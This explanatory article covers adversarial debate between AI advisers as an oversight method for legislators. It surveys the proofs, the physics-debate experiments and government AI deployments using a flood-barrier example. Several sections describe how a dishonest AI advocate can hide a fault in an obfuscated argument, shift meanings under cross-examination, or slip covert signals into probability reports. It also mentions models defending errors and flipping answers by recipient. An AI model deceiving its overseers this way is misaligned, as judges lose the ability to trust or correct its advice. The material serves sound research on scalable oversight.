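# Adversarial debate between rival AI advisers before legislators and officials

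## What a debate between AI advisers is and why officials might want one

In a debate between AI advisers, two AI systems argue for different answers to the same question before a person or group who then decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), researchers at OpenAI, proposed the idea in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more or reason better than they do. Governments have since begun to take advice from AI systems, and Špecián (2024), in *Machine Advisors*, suggests debate between them as one of several safeguards for democratic assemblies.

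The proposal is meant to help officials when they must act on advice they cannot check. For example, a legislative committee might have to decide whether to fund a flood barrier across a river mouth, using a 200-page analysis produced by an AI system. The analysis argues in 60 linked steps, which include going from tide records to a forecast of sea level, then to the height of a once-in-a-century flood, the number of houses under water, the cost of the damage, and eventually a recommendation to build. No member of the committee can check the steps, most of which take the results of earlier ones as inputs.

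The members could accept the analysis on trust, reject it and lose whatever is right in it, or look for an indirect test. Spot checks would be a weak test here. If exactly one step is wrong, and the committee can pay engineers to examine three steps picked at random, it will find the fault one time in twenty. The members could also ask the adviser for a simpler explanation. That may help them follow the argument, but a wrong step can still sound sensible in plain language.

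Legislators had much the same trouble with human experts. Špecián points out that experts overstate their certainty, sometimes resist admitting mistakes, and specialise so narrowly that legislators have to put the pieces together themselves. He expects AI advisers to do better in some ways, because they answer at once, work easily across disciplines and can explain technical points in everyday terms. But people understand little of how these models work internally, so a committee may end up with far more advice and no better way to check it.

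### How a debate runs

In a debate, the committee has a second AI system search for faults, and that system wins by finding them. A neutral person or office, called the moderator, sets the question beforehand, chooses the advocates and enforces the rules. An advocate is an AI system or person that argues for one answer; AI researchers often say "debater" instead. The judge is whoever decides, in this case the committee.

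Suppose the moderator asks whether the barrier would prevent more damage over fifty years than it costs to build and run. One advocate is assigned "yes" and the other "no", and both have the full analysis. Each opens with its best case. The advocate for "no" doesn't need to go through all 60 steps. It might argue that step 23, the forecast of how often severe storms will strike, uses records that stop in 1990. The advocate for "yes" says in its rebuttal that newer records would hardly change the result, which narrows the dispute from the 200-page analysis to one number.

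Cross-examination comes next. The advocates question each other, and the members may question both. One advocate might ask the other whether the forecast left out the storms since 1990, and how much the expected damage would change if it included them. Each advocate has to commit to precise claims, so the members can notice if it later contradicts itself, for example by giving a different figure. The members then look at the disputed page, or have their staff look up the storm records, and reach a verdict.

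Whether debate helps can be judged against two baselines. The simplest is unaided judgment, in which the judge answers without hearing any adviser. The other is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge may question it. Consultancy is fairly close to an official sitting alone with a chatbot. Its weakness is that the judge must rely on the adviser under suspicion to answer the questions. Špecián noted that the models available when he wrote sometimes held on to an error after the user had expressed doubt, and defended it with some ingenuity. If a coin toss decides which of two answers the adviser must defend, a judge who always believes the adviser will be right half the time.

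A debate wastes the committee's time if it leaves members no more accurate than they would be alone. If it improves on their unaided judgment but does no better than consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues its case, the second adviser adds expense without improving accuracy.

### The premise that lies are hard to defend

The procedure depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." In their version, two AI systems state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and one side's win is the other's loss. If the claim holds, a liar facing a capable opponent will usually lose, and the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues also give formal results about what a weak judge could decide this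 way, but they treat the claim itself as something to test in each setting.

"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure of Bali at first, having forgotten about the passport, and then sure of Alaska after Alice's objection, not knowing about the expedited service. The debate therefore continues until one side believes that nothing more it could add would change the judge's mind, even if the judge feels ready to decide sooner.

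The example also shows why a debate can be short. The two sides follow one line of argument to its end, without comparing the beaches or the summer temperatures, and Alice loses if she switches her answer to Hawaii halfway through. Similarly, the committee could learn something about the whole flood analysis from an hour spent on step 23, provided the advocate for "no" picked the weakest step it could find and the advocate for "yes" defended it as well as anyone could.

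Lying in a debate should be harder than telling the truth, because each lie needs another to support it, and sooner or later one of them contradicts a fact that the judge can see. Irving and colleagues tried this in a game with human players, in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. Each debater may reveal a single pixel. Suppose the picture shows a cat, and the honest player marks a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. The liar has to explain the green, and says that it is a blade of grass with a dog behind it. But then there should also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They found it extremely difficult to lie once the players knew the game, though they played it only informally and left proper trials for later.

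In one simpler experiment, the judge was a small image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. With pixels chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the games if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% if it didn't. So about half of the improvement came from making the liar commit to an answer, which is a point in favour of cross-examination. The result applies only partly to a committee, because neither program could fake a pixel, while advocates can make claims about storms that nobody in the room can look up.

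Irving and colleagues list several ways in which the premise could fail with human judges. A judge may start with a false belief about the answer and refuse to give it up. One advocate's refutation of the other may rest on premises that both accept but the judge does not. Or the argument may come down to a single inference that still contains many terms the judge doesn't know. Some questions are also too hard for anyone to settle in the time available. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward an advocate that admits ignorance and can show that the ignorance is justified, but they concede that this needs a balance, since debate would be useless if "nobody can know" always won.

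Unlike the flood-barrier debate, their design lets both systems choose their answers, and even choose the same one, so that neither has to lie. When a moderator assigns "yes" and "no", and one of the two is correct, the other advocate must argue for the wrong answer. Their proposal was also mainly a method of training AI systems, which could afterwards answer without a debate. A committee would want to hear the arguments before it voted.

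### AI advice in government in 2025 and 2026

Governments that now take advice from AI systems mostly hear one side at a time. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, an interim inquiry by the campaigning research organisation AlgorithmWatch, covers Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots to structure his thoughts. He speaks his ideas in, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, reflects, and repeats this four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom of information rules, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his function as minister. Both statements may be true if "function" is read narrowly, but the thoughts he structures with chatbots seem very likely to influence his ministry's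 decisions.

Civil servants also have their own AI tools. The British government's Redbox, which could present information as a cabinet note, had more than 6,000 users in the summer of 2025. By October the government was winding it down as departments moved to commercial products. Switzerland has GovGPT, which is built on a model from Meta. Swiss media mention it repeatedly, but official websites do not. A few mostly American vendors supply the underlying models in these countries, which limits the choice of rivals for a debate.

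AlgorithmWatch also ran small tests with prompts like those officials might write. In one, the prompt asked for an evidence-based answer that acknowledged uncertainties, and named the politician who would receive it. Replacing a politician of the centre-left SPD with one of the centre-right CDU reversed the model's answer about which policy the evidence most strongly supported. This did not happen in every test, and the organisation does not claim to know how common it is. Still, this sensitivity to the recipient's name may be the best practical reason for wanting a debate. An official who sees one answer cannot tell that a different name would have produced the opposite one. If two advocates argued the question, the official would at least see both answers.

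Hosford (2026), in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*, reported in August that the Irish government allows civil servants to use certain AI tools, but not to generate answers to questions from TDs, the members of the lower house (the Dáil). Meanwhile, Burne (2026), in *AI creating Dáil 'bottleneck' due to surge in parliamentary questions being asked*, counted over 41,000 parliamentary questions by early June, up from 29,000 in the same period of 2025.

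In the United States, the Department of Government Efficiency introduced an AI tool intended to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in *AI in Government*, published on Schneier on Security, that such a tool cannot be an objective analyst because its sponsors have already decided what they want from it. If they are right, the tool acts as an advocate for its sponsors' goal, and no opposing adviser challenges it.

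The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in giving AI a formal role in government. In June 2025 its prime minister announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet and all federal boards from January 2026, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*. The plan seems to have gone ahead, at least for the boards. Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* dates the system's deployment on the boards to January 2026, and Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* describes its advisory membership in the present tense.

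On 2 September 2026 the cabinet approved a further step, the Cabinet AI Advisor. Its 32 specialised AI advisers assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject and draw their recommendations from an approved set of sources, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) adds that the system will connect new topics to past cabinet decisions and present final recommendations on each. The prime minister said the aim was "faster and more accurate decisions", as quoted in Al Amir's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (2026). Two weeks later the Executive Council of the emirate of Abu Dhabi held its first meeting using an AI platform, according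 to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026).

The thirty-two advisers divide the work by subject, and in the official description none of them argues against another's recommendation. An AI specialist interviewed in 24.ae's *32 مساعداً للذكاء الاصطناعي لدعم صناعة القرار الحكومي في الإمارات* (2026) said that people remain responsible for verifying the inputs and must answer for the final decision. This puts the ministers in the same position as the flood-barrier committee.

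None of these accounts describes a government holding debates between AI advisers. A government could be doing so without announcing it, since governments disclose little about their use of chatbots, but for now the case for the practice has to rely on evidence from other settings.

### Facts and value choices

A verdict on the flood barrier may concern a matter of fact, such as whether the barrier would hold back a five-metre surge, even if nobody learns the answer for decades. It may also concern a value choice, such as whether the town's safety deserves the money more than a new hospital does. Two members who agree on every fact can vote differently on that choice. Deciding whether the committee should fund the barrier involves both the facts and the value choice.

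The two are also mixed together inside the analysis. One of the 60 steps will set a discount rate, the percentage by which the analysis reduces the value of benefits for each year they are delayed. Avoiding 100 million of damage fifty years from now counts as about 61 million today at a rate of 1%, but only about 9 million at 5%. The rate depends partly on facts, such as expected economic growth, and partly on a decision about how much the people of the future should matter, though it looks like a technical setting. That decision could settle the recommendation by itself. Špecián argues more generally that advice is never only about accuracy, because any adviser has to put some considerations ahead of others and frame the advice for a lay audience.

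A judge is therefore "reliable" here to the extent that it reaches the correct answer where there is one. Researchers can measure this by counting how often judges pick the right side. They cannot do the same for value choices. A debate may still show the members what they would be giving up, but nobody can mark their final preference right or wrong as they could a flood forecast. Irving and colleagues remark that a person could believe in debate for telling cats from dogs but doubt it for complex moral questions.

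## What has been proved about debate with a weak judge

Irving and colleagues proved that an idealised judge who can check only one small step can still settle an enormous question correctly, if two perfect debaters choose which step to dispute.

### How one small check can settle a large question

Suppose the advocates disagree about how many houses a five-metre surge would flood in a district of eight streets. The true number is 400, but the first advocate says 430, and its opponent disputes the total. The first advocate must then split its claim into 190 houses in streets 1 to 4 and 240 in streets 5 to 8. The judge checks only that 190 and 240 make 430. Because the total is wrong, at least one of the two parts must be wrong, and the opponent points to the 240. The first advocate splits this into 90 houses in streets 5 and 6 and 150 in streets 7 and 8, and the opponent picks the 150. After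 one more split, the first advocate is claiming 105 houses in street 8. The judge has someone count them, the total is 75, and the first advocate loses.

The judge has done three additions and counted one street. A district of a million streets would need only about twenty splits, because each split halves the area in dispute. The liar could have put the 30 extra houses in a different street or spread them over several, but at least one street's figure would still have been too high. An advocate that said 400 and gave true figures at every split would have won, because any figure the opponent disputed would have been correct.

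Irving and colleagues describe the same descent for counting the prime numbers below a huge limit. Even the best known method takes far too long to count them exactly, but the judge only has to do the sums and test a single number at the end. The descent also works for a step-by-step calculation, such as a tide simulation. One advocate states where the simulation stands at the halfway point, and the other says which half contains the error.

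In the proofs, a computer program that runs in polynomial time takes the place of the human judge. Its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. If the work grows with the square, doubling the question's length quadruples the work. A program that has to try every combination may need twice as long for each added digit, which soon becomes impractical.

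Such a judge can answer easy questions alone, and can confirm the answers to harder ones if a single adviser shows it evidence that is quick to check. When a second adviser argues against the first, the first wins if it can make a statement *x* that the judge accepts whatever reply *y* the second makes. In symbols this is ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), where *q* is the question, *H* is the judge's test, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Each further exchange adds more of these alternating conditions, which lets the judge decide harder questions.

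If the number of statements can grow polynomially too, then debate with optimal play can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on turns.

Optimal play means that both sides always make the best possible statement, which is a demanding assumption. In the flooded district, the opponent had to know that the 240 was wrong and the 190 was right. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, point out that finding the flawed part may take far more computing than making up the parts did. Irving and colleagues call the comparison an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve all of PSPACE. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via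 Debate*, argue that AI's advantage over people probably lies less in computation than in facts it has learned about the world. If so, the theorem covers only part of what makes an AI adviser hard to check.

### Why it helps to question a saved copy

Words are often less precise than the figures for the eight streets. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about physics puzzles held at OpenAI in late 2019. In one, a debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If the opponent attacked the claim about displacement, the debater took "the iceberg" to mean only the ice, but if the opponent attacked the claim about the spill, the debater took it to mean the ice together with its air bubble. Each claim was defensible under one reading, but no reading supported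 both. The judge couldn't just rule against vague statements, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters has to be vague too.

They remedied this by letting the opponent question a copy of the debater, saved at the moment it made the claim. The copy has no record of which part the opponent went on to attack, so it can't fit its answer to the attack. If it says "only the ice", the opponent can show that the spill doesn't follow. If it says "the ice and the air", the opponent can deny that the displacement increased. If it gives different answers to a repeated question, the opponent can show them to the judge. A debater could still try to evade every question, and Barnes and colleagues concede that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the method.

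Commitment also extends the theorem to NEXP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has evidence, possibly exponentially long, that a computer could check in exponential time. In plain debate, the advocates must describe each halfway point within the transcript, so the method fails when a full description is longer than the judge can read. A shorter description would not help, because it would fit many situations and a liar could switch between them. With a saved copy, the opponent can ask for any single detail of the full description without anyone having to read the rest.

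People can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues suggested substitutes, such as teams of two in which one partner waits outside and later answers from the notes written up to that point. AI advocates are easy to copy. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, suggest asking the same model the question with the earlier messages removed from its input. A committee could therefore question an AI advocate in a way that no court can question a witness, provided the vendor doesn't change the model during the hearing.

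### Advocates with realistic computing power

The 2018 theorem leaves room for a dishonest advocate with modest computing power to make an obfuscated argument, which contains an error that neither side can find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues solved this problem for a narrower class of questions in their 2023 paper. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest advocate needs only polynomial time to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge needs much less time.

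The first advocate writes out every step of its reasoning, the opponent names one step as wrong, and the judge checks that step. In the simplest version, one human judgment is enough however long the argument is. The paper's motivating example is a law drafted by an AI system, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. With debate, people would have to read only a small, fixed number of the law's sentences.

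The drawback is that the whole argument has to be written out in steps that a person could judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare this to a programmer who must document how and why every piece of code works, so thoroughly that any plausible criticism is already answered in the text. The 200-page flood analysis would have to be longer still, with each of its 60 steps broken into smaller ones until a careful reader could say yes or no to each.

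People also disagree about small steps, so the 2023 paper includes a version in which the first advocate gives probabilities. In its example, the first advocate is an AI system reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study and estimates a three-in-four chance that a person would see a clear flaw in that study. If the opponent objects, raters look at the study, and the first advocate wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

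This version handles chance events, which the 2018 method cannot. Under that method, a dishonest advocate simulating fifty years of storms could choose a run of calm years that are each plausible but very unlikely together. Brown-Cohen and colleagues determine each event by combining a random number from each side, so neither side can steer the outcome.

In this version, the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it does grow with the square of a quantity *K*, which measures how far the final answer can move when individual judgments shift slightly. Even for an argument that rests on a single judgment, where *K* is about 1, the disputed step needs millions of ratings under the constants in the published protocol. Better constants would probably reduce this number greatly, but no committee could use the procedure as written.

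Li and colleagues have since found a way to avoid writing everything out, but it excludes fragile arguments. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 papers on a subject are sound and support it, and the first advocate says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so at least 17 of the 66 must be false. The opponent doesn't need to know which ones, because if it disputes one of the 66 at random, it has about a one-in-four chance of picking a false one. Over three such levels of claims, it has at least a 1-in-64 chance of catching the lie in each debate, so the advocates repeat the debate until a lie would almost certainly have come out. Checking everything would mean looking at nearly a million items.

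If the first advocate had said that 50 of the 99 papers supported the claim, a single false one could overturn the majority, and a random pick might have only a one-in-fifty chance of finding it. Under the rules of Li and colleagues, the opponent can show that the claim is too sensitive to small errors, and the first advocate then loses at once, even if the claim is true. They prove that honesty is then each side's best strategy whatever the other does. They also prove that no other method that can question human judgment but not look inside it can do substantially better on such problems. An analysis whose 60 steps must all be right is about as fragile as an argument can be, so it would lose under this rule unless the advocate found a sturdier way to support the recommendation.

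### How much the judge has to look at

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define "debate query complexity" as the smallest number of bits (yes-or-no digits) that the judge must read from the question and the transcript to decide correctly. For every question that debate can settle efficiently, this number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. They put it at around 20 for a question a million bits long.

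The number is so low because the judge checks only one step, and most of the bits it reads identify that step. The first advocate writes out the result of every step, and the opponent writes down the number of the step it disputes. Twenty binary digits are enough to identify one step in a million. The judge reads those and three more bits, which give the disputed result and the two earlier results it depends on. If every bit of the question matters to the answer, the judge must read at least as many bits as the logarithm of the question's length, and letting the judge sample at random saves almost nothing.

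Twenty bits may still take a long time to judge. Each step in the proof is a logical operation on two digits, which anyone can check in seconds. But a single query might also be whether storm records that stop in 1990 are good enough for a forecast, and the members could spend an afternoon on that. The paper also assumes that the advocates have unlimited computing power and know exactly how the judge decides. It leaves open whether the number of bits stays as low with realistic advocates, or when the debate depends on human values.

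### Which assumptions a committee hearing would meet

The proofs assume a zero-sum contest, in which one side can gain only what the other loses. Irving and colleagues warn against rewarding both sides for seeming honest, because the two could then agree on the same consistent lie. A moderator can easily write zero-sum scoring into the rules of a hearing, but those rules don't control what the AI advisers' vendors gain outside it. If both vendors would profit from a recommendation to buy more software, neither has much reason to build an advocate that argues against it.

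The advocates at a hearing would probably not be equal. If one is much stronger, it may tell lies that the other can't refute, so Irving and colleagues would use two copies of the same system. Both copies might miss the same errors, but a committee that hires advocates from rival vendors can't assume they are equally strong. It could hold the debate twice with the sides swapped, which would at least show whether one advocate wins from either side, but would double the listening time. Even equal advocates must be good enough to find the flaw, and the committee can't directly tell whether they are.

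The theorems also require that the question have a true answer, which a value choice doesn't, and that everyone accept in advance how the answers to its parts combine to answer it. For the flooded houses, the rule was addition. Comparing costs with benefits is also arithmetic, once the members have chosen a discount rate. But there is no agreed rule for weighing flood damage, lost fishing jobs and a spoiled view when deciding whether to build, so the theorems don't apply to that decision.

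The hardest condition to meet is that the judge must be right about the small steps. If the person sent to street 8 miscounts, the liar may win however well the opponent argued. Members can check a page or a storm record reliably enough, but many disputes will end at a technical judgment instead. Irving and colleagues think debate works once judges are good enough, and say nobody knows whether people are. They suggest a majority vote among several judges, and a committee already has several members who could vote. Voting helps with random slips, but much less with mistakes that most members share. The 2023 paper leaves open what happens when the judge is wrong about some of the questions.

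Wrong verdicts do more damage if AI systems learn from them. Lechner and colleagues studied debaters that must work out the truth from a judge's verdicts over many rounds. For some problems, debaters that would make at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge must make a number of mistakes proportional to *k* times *d* if the judge errs in *k* rounds. This would matter if the committee's advocates had learned to argue from such verdicts, though it doesn't describe a single hearing.

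Even if a hearing met all of these conditions, the proofs would cover only the verdict. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) examined what else an advocate can convey while winning honestly. They used the version of debate in which the advocate reports probabilities and the judge tolerates small inaccuracies. By shifting each reported probability slightly in one direction, the advocate could reveal more about an unrelated matter as the rounds went on, with little risk of losing. They propose checking for inaccuracies that persist over several rounds, which limits this freedom but doesn't remove it. In the flood hearing, an advocate that was right about the barrier could choose true arguments that also made members distrust the agency that opposed it.

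## Errors hidden in long policy analyses

Cross-examination made it harder for debaters to change what their words meant halfway through a debate, but they could still win with wrong answers. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater in the physics debates could often build an obfuscated argument. Both sides knew such an argument was wrong, but neither could find the faulty step, and Barnes and Christiano had no remedy for the problem.

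The judges in these debates were in much the same position as committee members. The first recruits, hired through an online service, were often inattentive or reasoned poorly, so the researchers kept only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. This left careful readers who couldn't have solved the puzzles alone. Each debate narrowed to one small claim for the judges to decide, much like the street-by-street count of flooded houses.

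### How to build an argument with a hidden fault

Suppose the advocate for "yes" must argue that the flood barrier will pay for itself, but privately expects that it won't. Barnes and Christiano's recipe is to look for a claim that is probably true if the barrier will pay for itself and has about an even chance of being true if it won't. The claim must be substantial enough to support the answer and sound like something an honest advocate would say. An example could be "Severe storms will be twice as frequent by 2060." The advocate then argues that this will happen and that, if it does, the barrier will pay for itself.

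If the barrier isn't worth its cost, at least one of these two statements is false, but the opponent can only guess which. The advocate defends each in the same way, with new claims that are again about as likely to be false as true. Eventually the advocate is either defending something true or has collected enough useful false claims to easily support the wrong answer.

Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic, in which exactly one claim is false and each round doubles the number of claims. After six rounds there are 64 claims, about as many as the flood analysis has steps. Each has a 1-in-64 chance of being the false one, so an opponent that picks one to attack will nearly always pick a true claim and lose.

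Their simplest illustration uses prime numbers. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test can show that such a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so an honest debater presents the test and a proof that it works. The dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number X and none above it, choosing X so that the two claims seem equally doubtful. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but saying which would mean finding out where the factors lie, and RSA encryption relies on that being impractically hard. The dishonest debater can likewise say that some part of the honest proof must be wrong, without being able to say which part.

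Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would succeed, because a judge could learn that checking the proof of a primality test is much easier than factoring. If nobody finds a fault in the proof, it probably has none. The judge had no such clue for the physics arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying, and the honest arguments were long and intricate too. Some honest arguments already had about 30 claims when less than half written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater on the smallest claims, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

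Whether a long argument is honest or obfuscated, the judge hears one debater say that a fault is too unlikely to matter and the other insist that there is one somewhere. Checking individual steps rarely helps the judge tell which kind it is, because every step the judge checks in an honest argument is right, and so is nearly every step in an obfuscated one. If the judge always rules against a debater who can't point to the fault, obfuscated arguments win. But if a debater can win just by insisting that there is a fault, a liar can defeat any long argument.

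The honest debater may have good reasons for its doubts but be unable to turn them into an argument. An engineer who has worked on twenty barriers might rightly think the damage figure is too high without knowing which step inflated it. Barnes and Christiano think experts can be justifiably 90% confident in far more claims than they could justify to a layperson in writing in a reasonable time.

This work shows that obfuscated arguments are possible, but not how often they would succeed. The team built the examples itself and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the faults in them. In free-form debates, it was less clear that such arguments helped a dishonest debater, because there were easier tricks that didn't need a hidden fault.

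### The chance that all 60 steps are right

Suppose each step of the flood analysis is 99% likely to be right, which is generous for a forecast. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 60 are right is 0.99 to the 60th power, or about 55%. For the committee to be 95% confident in the whole chain, each step would need to be about 99.91% likely to be right. Barnes and Christiano already thought 99% confidence was too much to expect of their judges, and 99.91% allows less than a tenth as much doubt.

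Spot checks still help very little. If a chain contains a single fault, six random checks will find it one time in ten. If all six checked steps are right, the chance that the whole chain is right rises only from 55% to 58%. A debate should do better, because the opponent can find the faulty step. But if the argument is obfuscated, the opponent can't find it, and its choice of a step to attack is no better than a random check.

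If an analysis has 60 independent steps, each 99% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is about 55%. But real steps aren't independent. One bad tide record might spoil ten steps at once, and when errors cluster like this, more analyses have none at all. The chance that all 60 steps are right could be as high as 99%, if errors always occur together, or as low as 40%, if no analysis ever has more than one. Many errors would also be too small to change the recommendation, so the recommendation is more likely to be right than the whole analysis is to be free of errors.

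### What makes a policy analysis vulnerable

An obfuscated argument needs claims that affect the answer but that nobody present can settle. Forecasts provide many of these. An advocate can say that storms will double by 2060, and the opponent can call this unlikely but can't show it to be false. The discount rate is also hard to attack, since both 1% and 5% have defenders, and the choice can reverse the recommendation even if every other step is correct.

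Errors are harder to trace when one model's output feeds into the next. In the flood analysis, a storm model produces surge heights, which determine the depth of water in each street, and a formula then uses those depths to estimate damage. If the final estimate looks too high, the error could be at any step. Each model may also look sensible on its own and go wrong only when the previous model's output falls outside the range it was designed for.

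Redundant evidence reduces the problem considerably. Suppose three teams work out each step separately, each is right 99% of the time, and the analysis uses the answer that at least two teams support. A step then goes wrong only if at least two teams get it wrong, which happens about 3 times in 10,000, and the chance that all 60 steps are right rises from 55% to about 98%. But this requires the teams to make mistakes independently. If all three use storm records that stop in 1990, they may well agree on the same wrong figure.

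A sensitivity test, which reruns the analysis with different inputs, can also help by showing which steps matter. If the barrier's benefits exceed its costs at every discount rate from 1% to 5%, the advocates don't need to argue about the rate. Suppose only eight of the 60 steps could overturn the recommendation on their own, and the committee examines six of them. If one of the eight contains a fault, the committee has a three in four chance of finding it. The tests can't reveal a fault that all the reruns share, such as a kind of damage that the models leave out or a misleading framing of the question.

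### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate for arguments in which neither side can find the fault. One advocate, the prover, splits its case into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Unlike doubly-efficient debate, this method doesn't require the first advocate to write out every step. The estimator doesn't have to identify which claim is false, but the prover must show that the estimator's probabilities are wrong, and in which direction.

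For the flood barrier, it would go roughly as follows:

1. The prover says that the barrier would pay for itself, and the estimator gives a probability that this is true. The prover receives a small starting reward if a random draw with that probability agrees with its answer.
2. The prover says whether the probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits its case into a few claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for these claims, including how they go together. For example, it might say that exactly one of them is false.
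4. A random draw from these new probabilities marks each claim true or false, and an agreed rule works out what follows for the larger claim. If the estimator's new probabilities don't fit its earlier one, the prover gains on average by having predicted the direction of the error. If it predicted the wrong direction, it loses.
5. The prover picks one of the claims, and the advocates repeat steps 2 to 4 on it.
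6. When a claim is small enough, the judge decides whether it is true. The prover gains or loses according to how far off the estimator was and whether it predicted the direction.

The estimator's score is always the reverse of the prover's. The stakes rise each round, so an estimator that gives false probabilities early and true ones later loses more when the prover exposes the change than it had gained.

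Suppose the prover is lying and exactly one of its 60 steps is false, but neither side has any idea which. The estimator says at the start that the conclusion is false. When the prover splits the argument into four parts of 15 steps, the estimator gives each part a 1-in-4 chance of containing the false step. The prover then splits one part into three, and the estimator gives each of those a 1-in-12 chance. When the last split reaches single steps, the estimator gives each a 1-in-60 chance of being false. These figures are consistent, so the prover gains nothing on average from the checks along the way.

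The judge then examines a single step. If the prover said the estimator was too pessimistic, the prover gains 1/60 of the final stake when the step is right, which happens 59 times in 60, and loses 59/60 of the stake when it is wrong. The average is exactly zero, and would be the same if the prover had said the estimator was too optimistic. The lying prover therefore gains nothing on average from the hidden fault, even though the estimator never found it.

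### Stability and what it guarantees

The protocol must also let an honest prover win against a lying estimator, which requires an assumption called stability. Roughly, small doubts about the parts of an argument must not add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. The July 2026 version of the paper gives a corrected definition using marginal probabilities, the chance that each claim is false taken by itself. An argument is ρ-stable (rho-stable) if, whenever each claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. This must hold however the errors are linked.

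The risk that an argument fails depends greatly on whether its errors are linked. In the earlier example, 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion that needs a majority, so the majority is lost if 17 of the 66 are unsound. If each has a 10% chance of being unsound and the faults are independent, this happens less than one time in a thousand. But if the faults come in groups of 17, perhaps because those papers used the same bad data, the majority can fail 39% of the time, even though each paper still has a 10% chance of being unsound. The argument is therefore stable with ρ at about 4. A chain in which all 60 steps must be right has ρ = 60, because a 1% doubt about each step can add up to a 60% doubt about the whole.

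With stability, an honest prover that can correctly answer every claim in its own argument can guarantee itself a certain average payoff, whatever the estimator does. Without stability, it may be unable to win even when it is right. The protection against liars doesn't depend on stability. For any lying prover, some estimator with comparable computing power keeps the prover's average gain close to zero. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as a condition for usefulness, not safety.

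This protection has two limits that would matter to a committee. It holds only on average over many questions, so the judge could still get the flood barrier wrong. The estimator also has to suit the particular prover it faces. A later protocol by Li and colleagues removes both limits for the same class of arguments. Another difficulty is that the proof only shows that good probabilities exist. Its procedure for constructing them uses the true answers, so nobody could run it on an open question, and training would have to find the probabilities some other way.

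Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that majority voting can make an unstable argument stable if there is enough independent evidence for each of its smallest claims. This is much like having three teams work out every step. But the protocol doesn't check whether the evidence is independent. If it isn't, and the prover relies on voting for stability, the protection against liars may fail too. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) leaves open whether a human judge who sees three pieces of evidence could tell if they are independent. To check this, a committee would have to find out where each team got its data.

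### A sound case with a narrow margin

Suppose the barrier costs 100 million, would prevent damage worth 105 million, and every one of the 60 steps is correct. The case for building it is sound, but if the analysis had overstated either the number of houses or the damage to each house by 5%, there would be no net benefit.

The lying estimator can now claim that the barrier won't pay for itself, and spread this false doubt evenly by giving each step a 1-in-60 chance of being wrong. The honest prover knows that every step is right but can have the judge check only one. The judge confirms that step, and the prover gains a sixtieth of the final stake. The lying prover with one hidden fault got the same result in 59 debates out of 60, so a single hearing would hardly help the committee tell an honest prover from a lying one.

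The moderator could restore the honest prover's guarantee by setting the stakes to suit an argument with ρ = 60. But the honest prover's average advantage over a liar would then be so small that the committee might need about as many debates as the analysis has steps, and it could check every step with the same effort. If the moderator sets stakes that suit sturdier arguments, the honest prover can't count on winning, and under the rule of Li and colleagues it would lose.

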